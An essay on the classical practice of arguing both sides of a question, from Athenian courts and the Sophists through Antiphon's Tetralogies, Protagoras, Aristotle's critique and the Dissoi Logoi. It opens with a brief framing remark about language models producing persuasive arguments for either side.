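# Arguing both sides, from the Sophists and Skeptics to language models

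## Opposed speeches in fifth-century Athens

Arguing both sides means making a case for and against the same claim, whether two speakers divide the work or one person does it all. Greek teachers and writers turned the practice into a method in the fifth century BCE, and philosophers in Greece and Rome kept it up for more than six centuries without agreeing on what it was good for. Protagoras taught it as a skill, and Plato feared its effect on students. Plato's own successors used it to look for the truth, while the Pyrrhonists, skeptics who took the philosopher Pyrrho as their model, used it to stop holding opinions about how things really are. Their disagreement matters again because a language model, a computer program that generates text, can now write a persuasive case for either side of most moral questions in seconds. A reader who finds both cases convincing might stop judging, or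 might conclude that convincing arguments are a poor guide to truth.

### Courts and assembly

Athens had no public prosecutor and no police force that investigated crimes. The injured man brought the charge himself, or in some kinds of case any volunteer could, and the trial consisted mainly of two long speeches. Bers and Lanni (2003) explain in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System* that each litigant spoke for himself, though he could give part of his time to a friend or relative. A water-clock, in which one pot drained into another, limited the speaking time, and an attendant plugged the hole while the clerk read out laws and evidence. No trial lasted more than a day. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, each side in a fourth-century dispute over more than five thousand drachmas had ten gallons of water for a first speech and three for a second.

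The city picked the presiding magistrate by lot, and he had no legal training. He did not stop speakers who wandered off the point or tell the jurors what the law was. Litigants looked up and quoted whatever laws helped them. If a litigant misquoted one, the only check was heckling from jurors and bystanders who knew better. The jurors then voted without giving reasons, and nobody could appeal.

Each year 6,000 Athenian men aged thirty or over took the juror's oath, and fourth-century panels had between 201 and 2,001 jurors. Most of the exact figures come from the fourth century, when the sources are fuller. Daniela Cammack, in a dissertation on Athenian democracy, argues that the courts were more distinctively democratic than the assembly, which modern readers tend to emphasize.

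The assembly, which voted on war, peace and policy, also worked by opposed speeches, and any male citizen could speak. Dēmos, an online reference work on Athenian democracy, quotes the orator Aeschines for the herald's repeated invitation, "Who wishes to address the Assembly?" In 427 BCE the assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted, and to enslave the women and children. It met again the next day to reconsider. Cleon, who had carried the first motion, defended it, and Diodotus spoke against it. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919 translation), reports that the two sides argued with nearly equal force and that Diodotus won by an almost even show of hands. A second ship, sent to cancel the order, left about a day and a night after the first and arrived when the commander at Mytilene had just read it.

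*The Mytilene Debate* (2002), a conference paper on the episode, repeats the usual scholarly reservation that Thucydides admitted composing some of what his speakers say, and that a modern reader can seldom separate report from reconstruction. The even match between Cleon and Diodotus is therefore partly the work of Thucydides, who wrote both speeches.

### The Sophists

A man who might lose his property, his citizenship or his life because of an hour's talk had good reason to pay for help. He could buy a speech from a professional speechwriter (*logographos*) and memorize it. Bers and Lanni note that litigants never admitted to this and liked to boast of their inexperience. A man who wanted a public career needed more than one speech, and he could pay for lessons.

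The Sophists were travelling teachers who, for a fee, offered higher education across the Greek world, especially in public speaking and the conduct of life. The word *sophistes* at first meant a sage or an expert of any kind, and during the fifth century it also came to mean a member of this new profession. *The Sophists* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects their success with the growing wealth of the Greek cities and with democracy, which made persuasion worth learning. The best known were Protagoras of Abdera (about 490–420 BCE), Gorgias of Leontini, Hippias, Prodicus and Thrasymachus. They lectured on everything from grammar to the origins of civilization, but according to Kahn (1998), in *Sophists*, rhetoric was their most important subject and earned them very large sums.

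The Sophists had no organization or common doctrine, and different Sophists took opposite sides in the big debate of their day, over whether morality rests on nature or convention. If anything united them, according to Gagarin (2002) in *Antiphon the Athenian*, it was an interest in speech and reasoning, particularly in arguing both sides of a subject and in how argument relates to truth.

The Sophists' contests drew crowds. Plato has Hippias boast that he regularly competed at question and answer at the Olympic Games and had never lost. Some people disliked the taste this gave the public. In Thucydides' version of the Mytilene debate, Cleon, a practised orator who was losing his majority, complains that Athenians deciding the fate of a city behave like "men who sit as spectators at exhibitions of sophists".

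### What opponents wrote about them

Almost everything the Sophists wrote is lost. The standard edition prints fewer than ten authentic fragments of Protagoras, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020) judges that a polemical purpose colours many, perhaps all, of the ancient reports about him. Plato is the largest single source, and he wanted his readers to see a gulf between the Sophists and his teacher, Socrates. According to *Sophistic method* (2020), Plato uses "sophist" to mean a foreigner who comes to Athens, sells lessons in excellence to rich and naive young men, and cannot deliver what he sells. *Wisdom for Sale?* argues that the constant talk of fees expresses contempt and is not evidence that the Sophists were the first to charge for wisdom.

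Other Athenians drew the line differently, or not at all. The comic playwright Aristophanes portrayed Socrates as a sophist, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)* takes as a sign that ordinary citizens could not easily tell his methods from theirs. The portrayal also shows that suspicion of sophists predates Plato. Some fifty years after Socrates' trial, Aeschines reminded a jury that Athens had condemned "the sophist Socrates". Plato himself was not crudely hostile to the sophists, and he has Socrates remark that Protagoras kept a good name through forty years of teaching.

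We can be fairly confident that fifth-century writers argued both sides of a question, as hostile witnesses reported, because a few texts that do this survive. The witnesses' testimony is much weaker evidence of motive, including whether the Sophists cared which side was true.

### One writer, two fathers and a javelin

Bers and Lanni point out that roughly a hundred Athenian court speeches survive, but almost never from both sides of one case. Antiphon's *Tetralogies* are valuable because they present both sides. Antiphon was an Athenian who wrote speeches for other men's trials and was a leading planner of the oligarchic coup of 411 BCE. For each of the three *Tetralogies*, he invented a homicide and wrote an accusation, a defence, a second accusation and a second defence.

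In the second set, a father accuses a young man of accidentally killing his son. He says the young man was throwing a javelin in the gymnasium when it struck the boy in the side and killed him instantly. He asks the jurors to bar the young man from the places where the law forbids killers to go.

The thrower's father replies that his son stood in his proper place among the other throwers and did as he had been told, and that the boy ran into the javelin's path. He argues that responsibility for an accident belongs to whoever made the error, and that only the boy made one. He concludes that the boy was his own killer and has already been punished for it.

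The arguments in the second round are better than those in the first. The accuser now adds that the master in charge had just told the boy to pick up the javelins, so the thrower misjudged the moment. He also argues that even if the boy was wrong to run across, he would still be alive if nobody had thrown, so the two share the killing and the survivor should not go free. The defence answers that if the master's order sent the boy across, the master is responsible. It adds that the other young men were throwing too, and the only difference is that nobody ran in front of their javelins. The text ends there, without a verdict.

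The two fathers agree about how the accident happened, as the defence says outright, but they disagree about whose act it was. Most of the four speeches concern what makes someone responsible for an accident, which no witness could settle, though another witness might settle why the boy was on the field. In the first *Tetralogy*, by contrast, nobody knows who killed a man and his slave at night, and both speakers argue from what was likely.

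The javelin problem seems to have been a topic of discussion at the time. In *Life of Pericles*, Plutarch says that the statesman Pericles spent a whole day with Protagoras discussing whether the javelin, the thrower or the judges of the contest were responsible "in the strictest sense" for a similar death. The story came from Pericles' son Xanthippus, who was angry about his allowance and wanted people to laugh at his father.

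Scholars have doubted that Antiphon wrote the *Tetralogies*, though no ancient writer questioned it, because the language has features of Ionic, another Greek dialect, and some of the law fits Athens badly. Gagarin accepts them as Antiphon's and dates them between 450 and 430. The reviewer of Gagarin's book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review remained unsure, since one speaker mentions paying many large war taxes, which is hard to believe before about 430. If Antiphon did not write the *Tetralogies*, some other writer of the period composed both sides. Scholars have also disputed whether the orator was the Antiphon who wrote philosophical treatises; most now think he was, according to Takhtajan's *Antiphon in the New Millennium* (2022).

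### Argument, evidence and truth

The Greek word *logos* (plural *logoi*) can mean a speech, a statement, an account or an argument, so saying that there are two opposed *logoi* on every question is ambiguous. It may mean that people can always make two opposed speeches, which is nearly a platitude, or that there are always two good arguments, which is a bold claim. An antilogy sets one *logos* against another on the same question, as in the speeches of the fathers in Antiphon.

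Persuasiveness is how strongly an argument moves those who hear it, whether or not its conclusion is true. Evidential weight is how far an argument makes its conclusion more likely to be true. A common modern way to make the second idea exact is to take some consideration E and a conclusion H, and to ask how much more probable E would be if H were true than if H were false:

P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

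If the ratio is 1, E is not evidence for or against H. The thrower's father tells the jurors that if he loses his son, his life will be "a life within the tomb". This may well move them, but he would grieve just as much if his son had been careless, so the plea has no bearing on whether his son was careless. The measure works best for questions of fact. When two people agree on the facts but dispute who is responsible, it is much less clear what would count as evidence, and the same is true of moral questions generally.

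Even strong evidence can support a false conclusion. In the first *Tetralogy*, a dying slave names his master's old enemy as the killer. His statement is surely some evidence against the man, who may still be innocent.

Antiphon's speakers distinguish the persuasive from the true and use the distinction against each other. The defending father warns the jurors that appearances favour the clever speaker, and the accuser replies that the father's subtleties make "a tale more plausible than true". Antiphon wrote both speeches, so warning against clever speech was evidently a rhetorical technique itself.

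To suspend judgment is to consider a claim and then neither affirm nor deny it. An Athenian juror could do this privately, but the procedure that Aristotle describes left him no way to record it. He received two bronze ballots, a pierced one for the plaintiff and a solid one for the defendant. He put one in the urn for votes that counted and the other in the urn for discards, and he was paid only if he handed in a token he got for voting. A juror with no opinion still had to vote for one side, which is one reason to distinguish suspending judgment from declining to act.

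### Four uses

Antiphon left no explanation of what his exercise was for, and people have argued both sides for at least four purposes. One is to win. A litigant who has worked out the other side's best case can answer it in advance or turn it against them, as the accuser does when he takes the claim that the boy was at fault and argues that the thrower shared the fault. For this purpose, an argument needs only to persuade the jurors hearing the case.

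Training requires even less, since nobody has to believe either speech, or even hear it. A student who writes for both the accuser and the defence learns to find arguments for whichever side he is given. The *Tetralogies* may have been used for something like this, though Gagarin thinks Antiphon wrote them for readers, and that the cases are too far-fetched to have given future litigants much practical help.

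Someone can also argue both sides to find out which is right. Many of the Academic skeptics, the heads and members of Plato's school who argued against every thesis put to them, said this was their purpose. Latin writers called the practice arguing *in utramque partem*, on either side. Unlike arguing to win or to train, arguing to find the truth works only if the more persuasive case is, more often than not, the one with stronger evidence. Otherwise, the comparison measures only the speakers' talent.

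The Pyrrhonists wanted the two cases to balance, so that the person weighing them would suspend judgment. If one side clearly won, the exercise had failed, and they looked for more to say for the weaker side. Their method therefore depends on how convincing the cases seem to the person judging, which a skilled enough speaker can change without adding any evidence.

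## Protagoras on making the weaker argument stronger

Protagoras wrote a work of opposed arguments, the *Antilogiai*, which is lost. His teaching on the subject survives mainly in two short reports. Diogenes Laertius writes in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), a third-century CE collection of philosophers' lives, that Protagoras was the first to hold that every matter has two opposed *logoi*, and the first to argue in that way. Aristotle, writing in the century after Protagoras died, says people were right to object to Protagoras's promise to make the weaker *logos* the stronger.

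The historian G. B. Kerferd, whose account Nerczuk (2019) sets out in *The Philosophical Basis of the Method of Antilogic*, thought Protagoras's innovation was to have one speaker make both arguments, as Antiphon did in his invented homicide cases. Protagoras would hardly deserve credit if the first report meant only that somebody will always disagree. He also seems to have meant "every matter" literally. One example in Pereira (2016), *As antilogias ou discursos duplos no pensamento de Protágoras*, comes from geometry, where a case for the other side is hardest to imagine. Geometers say that a tangent touches a circle at one point, and Protagoras answered that any line and circle we can see touch at several.

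According to the Roman philosopher Seneca, Protagoras claimed that one can argue either side of any question equally well, including the question whether every question has two sides. Diogenes does not say that the two *logoi* are equally good, and Seneca's version is hard to square with Aristotle's report, because a man who promises to strengthen the weaker *logos* must think that one of them is weaker to begin with. Seneca may have been describing the two cases after a trained speaker had worked on them. Diogenes' wording is the safer guide, but even that may need to be read loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Sophists suggests taking it to mean that a great many matters have two sides.

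### Weaker or worse

The Greek adjectives in the promise are *hetton* and *kreitton*. *Kreitton* is related to *kratos*, strength, and means stronger or superior, though a Greek could also use it where English has "better". *Hetton* means weaker or inferior. Neither word has to carry a moral judgment, but an English reader will almost certainly hear one in "the worse argument" when the discussion is about right and wrong. The historian of rhetoric Edward Schiappa therefore prefers "weaker" and "stronger" in his book *Protagoras and Logos* (1991, reissued 2003). According to *Reversing Perceptions Of Probability Through Self-Referential Argument* (2002), a conference paper on the phrase, Schiappa also objects to a familiar English version that adds a word not in the Greek, so that Protagoras makes the worse argument *seem* the better.

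How bad Protagoras's promise sounds depends on what he meant by "stronger." If he meant more persuasive, he was offering to help the side that would otherwise lose, as any advocate does. Diodotus did this on the second day of the Mytilene debate, when he argued for the policy that had lost the day before and saved the city's men. If Protagoras meant better supported by evidence, a speaker can keep the promise honestly, but only by finding new evidence or showing that the other side's evidence is weaker than it looked. The promise amounts to making injustice win only if "stronger" means morally better.

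The mathematician Eudoxus, a contemporary of Plato, reported that Protagoras taught his students to praise and blame the same person. This sounds like practice in persuasion, but we can't tell from the report whether Protagoras expected them to care which speech was deserved.

### The Worse Argument on stage

The earliest surviving interpretation of Protagoras' promise is in *Clouds*, a comedy by Aristophanes. It placed third at an Athenian festival in 423 BCE, when Protagoras was probably still alive, and survives in a partly revised text. In the play, a farmer named Strepsiades has a son who has run up debts on racehorses. Strepsiades has heard that the men in Socrates' school keep two arguments, "the Better, whatever that may mean, and the Worse", and that the Worse can win an unjust case. Strepsiades wants his son to learn the Worse so that he can avoid paying his creditors. The two arguments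 then come on stage as characters and compete for the boy.

Aristophanes makes the Better Argument the moral one but gives the Worse Argument most of the reasoning. The Better Argument describes how modestly boys used to behave and insults his rival, while the Worse Argument asks questions. When the Better Argument says that warm baths make men cowards, the Worse Argument gets him to agree that no son of Zeus was braver than Hercules, then asks who ever saw cold water in a bath of Hercules. (Greeks called hot springs "baths of Hercules.") When the Better Argument says that young men should keep away from the marketplace and its talk, the Worse Argument points out that Homer praised Nestor as a public speaker. These are fair replies to someone who accepts the authority of the myths. The defense he suggests to an adulterer is much worse. He advises the man to tell the husband that Zeus could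 not resist women either, and that a mortal can hardly be stronger than a god. The Better Argument eventually gives up.

Comedy is weak evidence for what anyone taught, and this comedy is about Socrates. But the jokes only work if the audience already knew the phrase, so the promise must have been notorious within Protagoras' lifetime. The play also shows people's fear that a teacher who could strengthen a weak case would sell the skill to men with bad cases. Nerczuk traces the later picture of the sophist as an unscrupulous manipulator partly to this moral reading of the promise, which readers combined with the claim about two *logoi*.

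Schiappa draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same scene. The Worse Argument says that thinkers gave him his name because he was the first to argue against established customs and laws, so "weaker" might describe a position that lacks the backing of tradition. The 2002 paper summarizes this reading as saying that Protagoras wanted to help the downtrodden become strong and displace the old order. It objects that Schiappa dismisses Aristotle as prejudiced without explaining how Aristotle came to misunderstand the phrase. The play also supports this reading poorly, since the man who wants the weaker argument is a debtor trying to cheat. A more modest reading is easier to believe. A position can be weak because nobody has yet argued well for it, and a teacher can promise to fix that without promising anything about the social order.

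### The strong man's defence

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle mentions Protagoras's promise in a list of arguments that look sound but are not. Suppose a man is on trial for violent assault. If he is weak, he can say that he was unlikely to attack anybody. If he is strong, he can say the same, because he must have known everyone would suspect him. Aristotle grants that both men seem unlikely to be guilty, but he thinks only the weak man really is. The strong man's guilt is unlikely only if we assume that he foresaw the suspicion and let it stop him, and he leaves that assumption out. Aristotle compares this argument to a couplet by the tragic poet Agathon, which says that improbable things will probably happen. Improbable things do happen, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that they are probable.

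Suppose a hundred strong men and a hundred weak men each have a grudge against someone. If none of them thought about suspicion, twenty of the strong men and two of the weak men would attack their enemy. Now suppose that half of the strong attackers hold back because they would be the obvious suspects. Ten strong men still attack, compared with two weak men, so a strong man remains five times as likely to be guilty. His argument has some evidential weight, since fear of suspicion halves the probability that he attacked. But he would be as unlikely to be guilty as a weak man only if that fear stopped nine in ten of the strong attackers.

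So Aristotle is right that the two defences are unequal, though "fraud", the English translation's word, seems too harsh. *Reversing Perceptions Of Probability Through Self-Referential Argument* defends the strong man by pointing out that people take account of what others expect of them, so a prediction about someone can change what he does. It also acknowledges a difficulty with this defence, which is that a cunning strong man might foresee that the jurors would think him too obvious a suspect, and attack for that very reason. The jurors could then take that into account too, and the argument gives them no reason to stop at any particular step.

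It is doubtful that the argument was Protagoras' own. Aristotle associates it with a handbook by Corax, a half-legendary Sicilian teacher of rhetoric, and uses it to explain what Protagoras' phrase meant. Aristotle also thought that true claims are generally easier to argue for, so he would have been inclined to suspect a trick whenever the weaker side won.

Diogenes Laertius tells a story in which Protagoras argues rather like the strong man. Protagoras asked his pupil Euathlus for his fee, and Euathlus replied that he had not yet won a case. Protagoras answered that if he himself won a suit for the money, Euathlus would have to pay because he had lost, and that if Euathlus won it, he would have to pay because he had now won a case. The story is probably a reworking of one about Corax and his pupil Tisias, in which the pupil has an answer. If he wins, the court has released him from paying,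 and if he loses, he has still not won a case. The two arguments are a neat example of opposed *logoi*. Each speaker appeals to the verdict when it suits him and to the contract when it does not, and the flaw becomes clear when one asks which of the two should settle the debt.

### Better, but no truer

Plato, an opponent of Protagoras, gives the most sympathetic account of his work. In *Theaetetus* (1921 translation), Socrates imagines how Protagoras, by then dead for about twenty years, would defend himself. Food tastes bitter to a sick man and pleasant to a healthy one. According to this defence, neither man is mistaken about how it tastes to him, but the healthy man's condition is better, and a doctor uses drugs to bring the patient into it. A teacher similarly uses words to replace worse states of mind with ones that are "better than the others, but in no wise truer", since everyone's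 beliefs are already true for the person who holds them.

Likewise, whatever seems just to a city is just for that city, for as long as it thinks so, and a wise orator makes beneficial things seem just to it in place of harmful ones. Plato does not use the words "weaker" and "stronger" in this speech, so its connection with the promise is an inference, though a natural one. The weaker *logos* would be the beneficial view that the citizens do not yet hold, and making it stronger would mean persuading them of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Protagoras treats the speech as a composition by Plato that probably conveys some of Protagoras' views.

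The comparison with medicine fails because a speech, unlike a medical treatment, can change the opinion by which its result is judged. A patient who has recovered would say he feels better whatever the doctor had told him. A city that has changed its mind about justice will also think it has improved, but it would think so after listening to a flatterer too. To distinguish the wise orator from the flatterer, Protagoras needs facts about benefit that persuasion cannot alter. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Sophists gives the example of a city that at first ignores its obligations to others, then hears that keeping treaties serves its long-term interest. Whether keeping treaties serves that interest does not depend on what the city believes. Plato noticed the problem too, and his Socrates suggests that the doctrine would be safest if Protagoras limited it to things like hot and sweet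 and conceded that some people know more than others about health.

Plato's Protagoras also complains that Socrates has been scoring points. He says that a man in a contest may trip up his opponent as much as he can, but in a serious discussion he should help his opponent up and show him only the mistakes that are the opponent's own. Plato evidently thought it believable that Protagoras would draw this distinction, which counts a little against the idea that Protagoras cared only about winning.

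### A day spent on a javelin

The closest thing we have to a worked example is Plutarch's anecdote that Pericles and Protagoras spent a day discussing an accidental death by javelin. They were trying to decide whether the javelin, the thrower or the umpires were responsible "according to the most correct reasoning". Blaming the javelin was more reasonable than it sounds, because Athens had a court that tried objects that had killed someone.

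Nobody in the story disputes what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Protagoras, following a suggestion by the Italian scholar Mario Untersteiner, assigns each answer to a different person. A physician would name the javelin as the cause of death, the umpire would name the thrower, and the organizer of the games would name the umpires. A speaker can argue for or against the responsibility of the javelin, the thrower and the umpires, which gives three pairs of opposed *logoi*. On this interpretation, Protagoras thought each point of view had some merit and looked for the *logos* that best suited the particular case, without claiming that the same answer would be right everywhere. Making the weaker *logos* stronger would then mean identifying the more correct of the two and arguing it well enough to prevail.

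This reading fits both the phrase about the most correct reasoning and Protagoras' known interest in correctness of language. It also explains how the discussion could fill a day. But Plutarch does not report how the two men argued or what they concluded. Untersteiner added the physician and the organizer.

The reading also leaves open what a *logos* has to suit. If it only has to suit the client, the reading describes the practice Aristophanes mocked. If it has to suit the question, a doctor who says that the javelin caused the wound and a judge who says that the thrower should go into exile may both be right, because they are answering different questions. The harder case is a dispute in which everyone agrees on the question, such as whether this young man should be punished. Saying that the answer depends on your point of view doesn't help the people who have to vote on it.

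### If each side is true for its holder

The same difficulty affects Protagoras' most famous sentence. He opened another lost book, *Truth*, by declaring that "man is the measure of all things", both of what is so and of what is not. Plato takes this to mean that things are for each person as they appear to them. If a wind feels cold to me and warm to you, it is cold for me and warm for you, and no further fact about the wind makes one of us wrong. Ancient readers extended the principle from sensations to judgments of every kind, including those about which actions are right.

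If each person is the measure of what is true for them, the two *logoi* on a matter no longer oppose each other. "The wind is cold" and "the wind is not cold" are contradictory, but "the wind is cold for me" and "the wind is not cold for you" can both be true. The same holds if the measure is the city instead of the individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Sophists uses the example of girls exercising naked. If this is shameful in Athens and not shameful in Sparta, Athenians and Spartans do not contradict each other about it. Diogenes Laertius even reports that Protagoras, though famous for teaching people how to contradict, used an argument to show that contradiction is impossible.

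Scholars have tried to fit the two claims together in different ways. According to Pereira, the philosopher Jonathan Barnes held that the measure sentence forces us to accept opposed claims as equally good, since we would have as much reason for one as for the other. Pereira replies that the two *logoi* present a matter as undecided, and that the measure sentence is about how a human being then has to decide it, by some measure, however makeshift. This reading seems closer to the life of a Greek city, where two citizens may each hold a view that is true for him, but the assembly cannot both kill the men of Mytilene and spare them. Even if truth were private, the speakers would still oppose each other, because they are trying to get the same assembly to do incompatible things.

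Critics from Democritus onwards objected that the measure sentence refutes itself. The version in the *Theaetetus* runs roughly as follows:

1. Protagoras holds that everyone's beliefs are true.
2. Most people believe that Protagoras is wrong about this.
3. By his own principle, he has to grant that their belief is true.
4. So he has to grant that his own principle is false.

Plato adds that the critics are under no such pressure, since they never agreed that everyone's beliefs are true.

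The reply is that the argument leaves out a qualification. Protagoras held that a belief is true *for* the person who has it. With that qualification restored, the third step shows only that his principle is false for the people who reject it, and it can still be true for him. This blocks the argument in the form above, but scholars disagree about whether it successfully defends his principle.

But if Protagoras can say only that his principle is true for him, a critic has no reason to adopt it, and he cannot tell her that she has missed anything. We can also ask whether it is simply true that the principle is true for him. If it is, then at least one truth is not relative to anyone. If it is true only for him, the same question comes up again. And if nobody can be wrong, it is hard to see what two people are doing when they argue. In the speech Plato wrote for him, Protagoras answers this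 last point by saying that argument changes people for the better without correcting them. So he can give up disagreement about truth and keep persuasion, provided that some states really are better than others.

### Why he did not suspend judgment

No reliable source reports that Protagoras stopped holding opinions, though someone who believed that every matter has two opposed *logoi* might well do so. The nearest he came was the opening of his book on the gods, where he writes that he can know "neither that they exist nor that they do not exist", nor what they look like. Pereira calls this suspending judgment, which is fair on this one subject, since Protagoras declines to say whether the gods exist. But the reasons he gives are that the matter is obscure and human life is short. He does not mention equally good arguments on either side, and he does not extend the conclusion to justice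 or politics.

One late report does present Protagoras as a more general doubter. The Christian commentator Didymus the Blind, writing in the fourth century CE, reports him as saying that he appears to be sitting to those who are present but not to those who are absent, so it is unclear whether he is sitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Sophists judges this a garbled version of the measure doctrine, which should imply that he is sitting for the people in the room. Sextus Empiricus, who did recommend suspending judgment, refused to count Protagoras as a fellow skeptic.

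Protagoras had practical reasons to go further than the two *logoi*. His pupils would speak in courts and assemblies that had to decide by the end of the day. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he says he teaches good deliberation about a man's own household and the affairs of the city, so that his pupil will be as capable as possible of acting and speaking in the city's interest.

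## The Dissoi Logoi on good and bad, just and unjust

Protagoras' own collection of opposed arguments is lost, but a short work by an unknown Greek author gives a good idea of what one could look like. The manuscripts give it no title, so scholars call it the *Dissoi Logoi*, "double" or "contrasting" arguments, after its first two words. It runs to a few thousand words in T. M. Robinson's 1979 English translation. Each of the first four chapters takes a pair of opposites: good and bad, seemly and shameful, just and unjust, true and false. The author first argues that the two are the same (the identity thesis) and then that they are different (the difference thesis). In the first chapter, he says he agrees with each thesis.

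### Date and survival

The author wrote in Doric, the Greek dialect of the Peloponnese and parts of Sicily and southern Italy. Gagarin and Woodruff (1995) point out in the introduction to their translation of the *Dissoi Logoi* that this may show where he came from, or only that his audience spoke Doric.

The main clue to the date of the *Dissoi Logoi* is a list of victories that were good for the winners and bad for the losers. The author says he will start with "the most recent events" and names the Spartans' victory over the Athenians and their allies, which most naturally refers to the end of the Peloponnesian War in 404 BCE. Most scholars therefore think he wrote within about ten years of it, before the next big war among the Greek cities, which would have been a more recent example.

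Thomas Conley argued in 1985 that the work is much later, from the Byzantine period. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *On the Unity of the Dissoi Logoi*, calls his grounds very weak. The work contains lines of verse that survive nowhere else, a name for the followers of the philosopher Anaxagoras that occurs only once elsewhere in classical literature, and some unique Doric forms. A medieval schoolmaster is unlikely to have invented all of these. Molinelli (2018), in *Dissoi Logoi*, a doctoral thesis with a new edition of the text, proposes a smaller change, to between 355 and 338 BCE. His main reason is that an argument in chapter 7 closely resembles one in a speech by the Athenian writer Isocrates, usually dated to 355. But the usual date still looks best, because the resemblance doesn't show who borrowed from whom, and by 355 the Thebans had crushed the Spartans at Leuctra, so Sparta's defeat of Athens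 half a century earlier would have been an odd example of the most recent events.

The Dissoi Logoi survives because scribes copied it at the end of manuscripts of Sextus Empiricus, the Pyrrhonist. Molinelli counts twenty-two such manuscripts, in which the copyists say it is uncertain whether Sextus also wrote this work. Wolfsdorf supposes that an editor added it because he thought it was an early example of skeptical argument. The text breaks off partway through advice on memorizing, and in most manuscripts a scribe has noted that the rest has not been found.

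### Good and bad

The author reports that some people hold the identity thesis, that good and bad are the same. They say that the same thing is good for some and bad for others, or good for a person at one time and bad for him at another. He agrees with them and gives examples. Food, drink and sex are bad for the sick but good for a healthy person who needs them. Illness is bad for the sick but good for doctors, and death is bad for those who die but good for undertakers and gravediggers. Broken pots are good for potters, and worn-out shoes for cobblers. He also gives examples from war, working back from Sparta's victory through the Persian Wars and the fall of Troy to the gods' defeat of the Giants, which was good for the gods and bad for the Giants.

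He then argues the opposite. "I myself also distinguish the two," he writes, and he imagines questioning a man who believes that good and bad are the same. He asks whether the man has ever done his parents any good, and the man answers that he has done them a great deal. Then he ought to do them a great deal of harm, if good and bad are the same. By the same reasoning, if he has helped his relatives, he was harming them, and if he has harmed his enemies, he has done them a great service. Beggars, whom everyone pities for their many troubles, must also be very well off, and the King of Persia, with all his blessings, is in the same condition as a beggar.

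Editors disagree about the Greek of the question about parents. In Molinelli's text the parents have benefited the child, who therefore owes them great evils. This makes better sense of the debt. In both versions the questioner uses the same trick, replacing "good" with "bad" in a sentence and leaving the rest unchanged.

The author ends the chapter by saying that he has tried only to show that the good is different from the bad, not to explain what the good is.

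### Just and unjust

Chapter 3 has the same plan, but its examples are more serious. The author says he will try to defend the view that just and unjust are the same, and he begins by arguing that it can be just to lie. If your father or mother needs a medicine and refuses to take it, it is just to hide it in their food or drink. If someone in your household is about to kill himself with a sword or a rope, it is just to steal it, or to take it by force if you arrive too late to steal it. If your father's enemies have overpowered him and he is in jail under sentence of death, it is just to break through the wall and get him out, even though the building is public property.

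He then imagines a captured man who swears to the enemy that he will betray his city if they let him go. The author thinks keeping this oath would not be just, and that the man should break it to save his city, his friends and the temples of his ancestors. The author also argues that even robbing temples can be just, if a foreign invader is about to conquer Greece and Greece's survival depends on the treasure at Delphi and Olympia.

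These were probably stock examples. Xenophon, a follower of Socrates, has Socrates use versions of the medicine and the sword in his *Memorabilia*. Molinelli thinks the author took them from there, which is possible if the text is as late as Molinelli believes. The examples work a little differently from those in chapter 1, where the author argues that illness is both good and bad by naming one group for whom it is good and another for whom it is bad. Here he argues only that deceiving someone can be just, and leaves the reader to supply the more familiar point that it is usually unjust. This establishes that rules such as "do not lie" and "keep your oaths" have exceptions, which is a much weaker claim than that just and unjust are the same.

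In the second speech, the questioner returns and asks those who say that just and unjust are the same whether they have ever done anything just to their parents. If they have, then on their view it was also unjust. If they know that some man is just, they also know that he is unjust, and by the same reasoning that he is both big and small. If stealing from the enemy is just, it is also unjust.

He never returns to the medicine, the prison wall or the oath, and he doesn't say that the son should have told his father what was in the soup. He disputes only his opponent's evidence from the poets. In the first speech, his opponent had quoted Aeschylus, who wrote that a god does not stand aloof from a just deception, and had added that the best painters and tragedians are those who deceive the most. He answers that justice has no place in the arts, and that poets write to give pleasure, not to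 tell the truth. The objection is fair, since a poet who wanted only a striking line might have written the same words whether or not they were true.

### The pile of customs

Chapter 2 is about the *kalon* and the *aischron*, which Robinson translates as "seemly" and "shameful". Another English version has "fine" for *kalon*, and the two words also mean "beautiful" and "ugly". Much of the first speech lists foreign customs. Spartans think it seemly for girls to exercise naked, but Ionians think it shameful. Thracians tattoo their girls as an adornment, while elsewhere a tattoo is a punishment for criminals. The Massagetae, a people of the steppe, cut up their parents and eat them, and think there is no finer tomb than one's own children. A man who did this in Greece would be driven out and die miserably.

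The author imagines ordering all mankind to put everything they each consider shameful in one pile, and then to take away whatever they each consider seemly. Nothing would be left, he says, because "not everyone has the same views". Herodotus has two similar thought experiments in his *Histories*, and the author probably knew them.

In the second speech he professes astonishment. If the things were shameful when people brought them, how can they be seemly when people take them away? People who had brought horses or cattle would not have led away something else. If they had brought gold, they would not have gone home with brass, and nobody who brought an ugly man would take him away handsome. (The last example is better in Greek, where "ugly" and "shameful" are one word.)

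This reply assumes that being shameful is like being gold, which stays gold whoever carries it. If so, some of the people emptying the pile are mistaken. But the defender of the first speech can also agree that nothing changes in the pile. Eating one's parents was shameful among Greeks when the Greeks threw it in, and it is still shameful among Greeks when the Massagetae carry it home. The two sides disagree about whether there is anything more to being shameful than a people's disapproval. The experiment can't settle this, because people would empty the pile whether they were wrong about what is shameful or there was nothing to be wrong about.

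The pile also probably wouldn't be empty, since that would require every act condemned anywhere to be admired somewhere else. The author mentions a people who approve of eating their parents, but none who approve of betraying friends.

### The missing qualifiers

On a quick reading, the two speeches in each chapter seem to cancel out. The first piles up examples that nobody would dispute, and the second draws consequences that nobody could accept. But they are not about the same claim. In chapter 1 the first speech shows that

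illness is bad for the sick and good for doctors,

and the second speech makes fun of the idea that

illness is bad for the sick and good for the sick.

The first of these is true and the second is false, and those two judgments don't conflict. Similarly, the first speech says that girls exercising naked is seemly in Sparta and shameful in Ionia. The second accuses its opponent of believing that it is both seemly and shameful in Sparta. In each case the first speech qualifies "good" or "seemly" with a phrase such as *for doctors* or *in Sparta*, and the second speech ignores the qualifier. Molinelli concludes that the two theses, properly understood, are compatible.

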